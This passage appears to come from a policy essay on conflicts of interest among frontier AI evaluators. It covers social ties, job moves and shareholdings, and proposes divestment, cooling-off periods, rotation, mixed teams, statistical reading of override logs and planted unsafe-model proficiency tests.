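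Kalkar and colleagues warn that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and that many of those people work for the labs or have contracts with them. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), who describe "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab staff. If both groups have the same friends and similar beliefs about which dangers matter, they may overlook the same things.

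In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR wrote that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. According to The Impact Job's *All Employers*, a set of recruitment profiles, more than 200 people a week use Constellation's workspace in Berkeley, California, and people from its programmes have gone on to METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and the American and British government institutes. Constellation's profile presents these connections as a strength, and for someone learning the field they probably are.

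Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under that standard. METR's disclosure doesn't name anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether the six staff working inside Anthropic have ties of this kind. METR does keep some distance from the labs in other ways. It takes no fees from them, refuses donations from their employees, and has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. But evaluators who write frankly about a company can still fail to think of awkward questions about it.

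People also move between the labs and the organisations that test them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. None of these moves is evidence of favouritism, and an institute that refused to hire from the labs would struggle to find people who know how frontier models are trained.

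Former employees of a lab may still own shares in it, which could lose value if a launch goes badly. Anthropic's independence criterion bars evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate, and Kalkar and colleagues would extend the ban to immediate family. Neither rule covers shares in a competitor, although an evaluator who owns OpenAI stock could gain from a harsh finding about Anthropic.

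### Which safeguards are worth the cost

Divestment should come first, because it removes a clear conflict of interest without losing anyone's expertise. Evaluators should sell their shares in every frontier lab, not just the one they are testing. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell, so people who can't sell them yet should work on research or test design until they can. Evaluators whose partners work at a frontier lab should also move to those roles. An evaluating organisation can't ban friendships, but it could publish how many members of each team have close friends at the lab they are testing. It should also check for conflicts automatically before assigning anyone, as the Federal Reserve did.

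Cooling-off periods, which bar people from certain jobs for a time after they leave a post, should be narrow. A ban on all lab jobs would drive away skilled people and remove a reward for doing good work. Barring evaluators for one year from joining a lab whose evaluation they have just led would address the favouritism that Cornaggia and colleagues found. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from changing jobs, so the ban would probably require a law for organisations based there. Until such a law exists, evaluators should report any job approach from a lab immediately and stop working on that lab. If they leave to join it, a colleague who covers another lab should reread their last year of findings.

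Rotation works less well for AI than for nuclear plants. An evaluator may need months to learn a lab's systems, and the replacement may come from the same social circle. A reasonable compromise is to change the lead evaluator every two or three years, with a few months' overlap. The lab shouldn't know the date of the change far in advance. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' reported profits and bad loans began to shift in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, which suggests some banks were preparing for a tougher visit.

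Having two different overseers examine a lab together is probably better than rotating them frequently. Before the 1994 change, state and federal regulators both supervised the same bank every year. When they began to alternate, ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. This conclusion depends on the tougher regulator having set the standard while both were present, which is plausible but hard to prove.

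A team might include an embedded evaluator, someone from a government institute, and a specialist who has never worked in AI, such as a fraud investigator or an epidemiologist. One member should work outside the lab and judge only the test plan and transcripts. That person will miss informal information and may misread technical details, but has no colleagues at the lab to disappoint. If the members disagree, the people deciding on the release should receive each conclusion.

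### Reading an override log

Suppose a lab publishes a log of every time evaluators concluded that a model shouldn't go ahead, and it lists ten objections and no overrides. At 95% confidence, the true override rate could still be as high as about 26%, because executives who overrule objections at that rate would have about a 5% chance of accepting ten in a row (0.74^10). Thirty objections without an override would lower the limit to about 10%, but a lab may take years to collect thirty findings about severe harm.

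The calculation also assumes that the objections are alike and independent of each other. Executives might accept ten objections to minor products but overrule the first that threatens an important launch. The log should therefore include what the lab stood to lose by accepting each objection.

A log with no overrides can also mean that evaluators have stopped objecting. In this invented example, the record seems to improve every year.

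| | Evaluations | Objections | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 12 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 1 | 0 |

The override rate falls from 25% to zero, while objections fall from 30% of evaluations to 2.5%. The models may have become safer, the tests may have become too easy, or evaluators may have learned from the three overrides in the first year that objecting was pointless.

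Planted cases could help tell these explanations apart. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing proficiency tests into evaluators' routine work so they don't know which cases are real. A lab could give its evaluators transcripts from a model that researchers deliberately made unsafe. If the team would have failed that model in the first year but passes a similar one in the third, its standard has dropped. The lab could also ask an outsider to judge a sample of passed models from the original evidence, without seeing the team's conclusion.

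Several other signs are worth tracking, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators agree to more softening edits each year | They have stopped arguing | Managers are catching real mistakes |
| Evaluators raise more problems informally and fewer in signed findings | They are sparing the lab a formal record | The problems are minor |
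| Outsiders judge the same evidence more harshly | The team's standard has slipped | The outsiders lack context |
| Models that passed later cause serious incidents | The tests or judgments were too lenient | Users did something no one could have foreseen |
| Lab executives contact the evaluators' superiors more often | The lab is going over the evaluators' heads | A launch is close and there is more to discuss |

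Informal advice needs particular attention because it may go unrecorded. GAO found that the OCC didn't track its examiners' informal recommendations, even though some bankers earned bonuses for avoiding formal criticism. An evaluator who mentions a flaw over lunch may get it fixed faster, but nobody reading the log later would know the flaw had existed.

Someone outside the evaluators' chain of command should compile these figures every year and send them to the board's safety committee. Small changes won't mean much, because Beyhaghi and colleagues needed about 25,000 examinations to detect differences of a few hundredths of a grade, and a lab may have only a few dozen evaluations. With so few, a planted case that evaluators wrongly pass is better evidence of a problem than a slight fall in the average.
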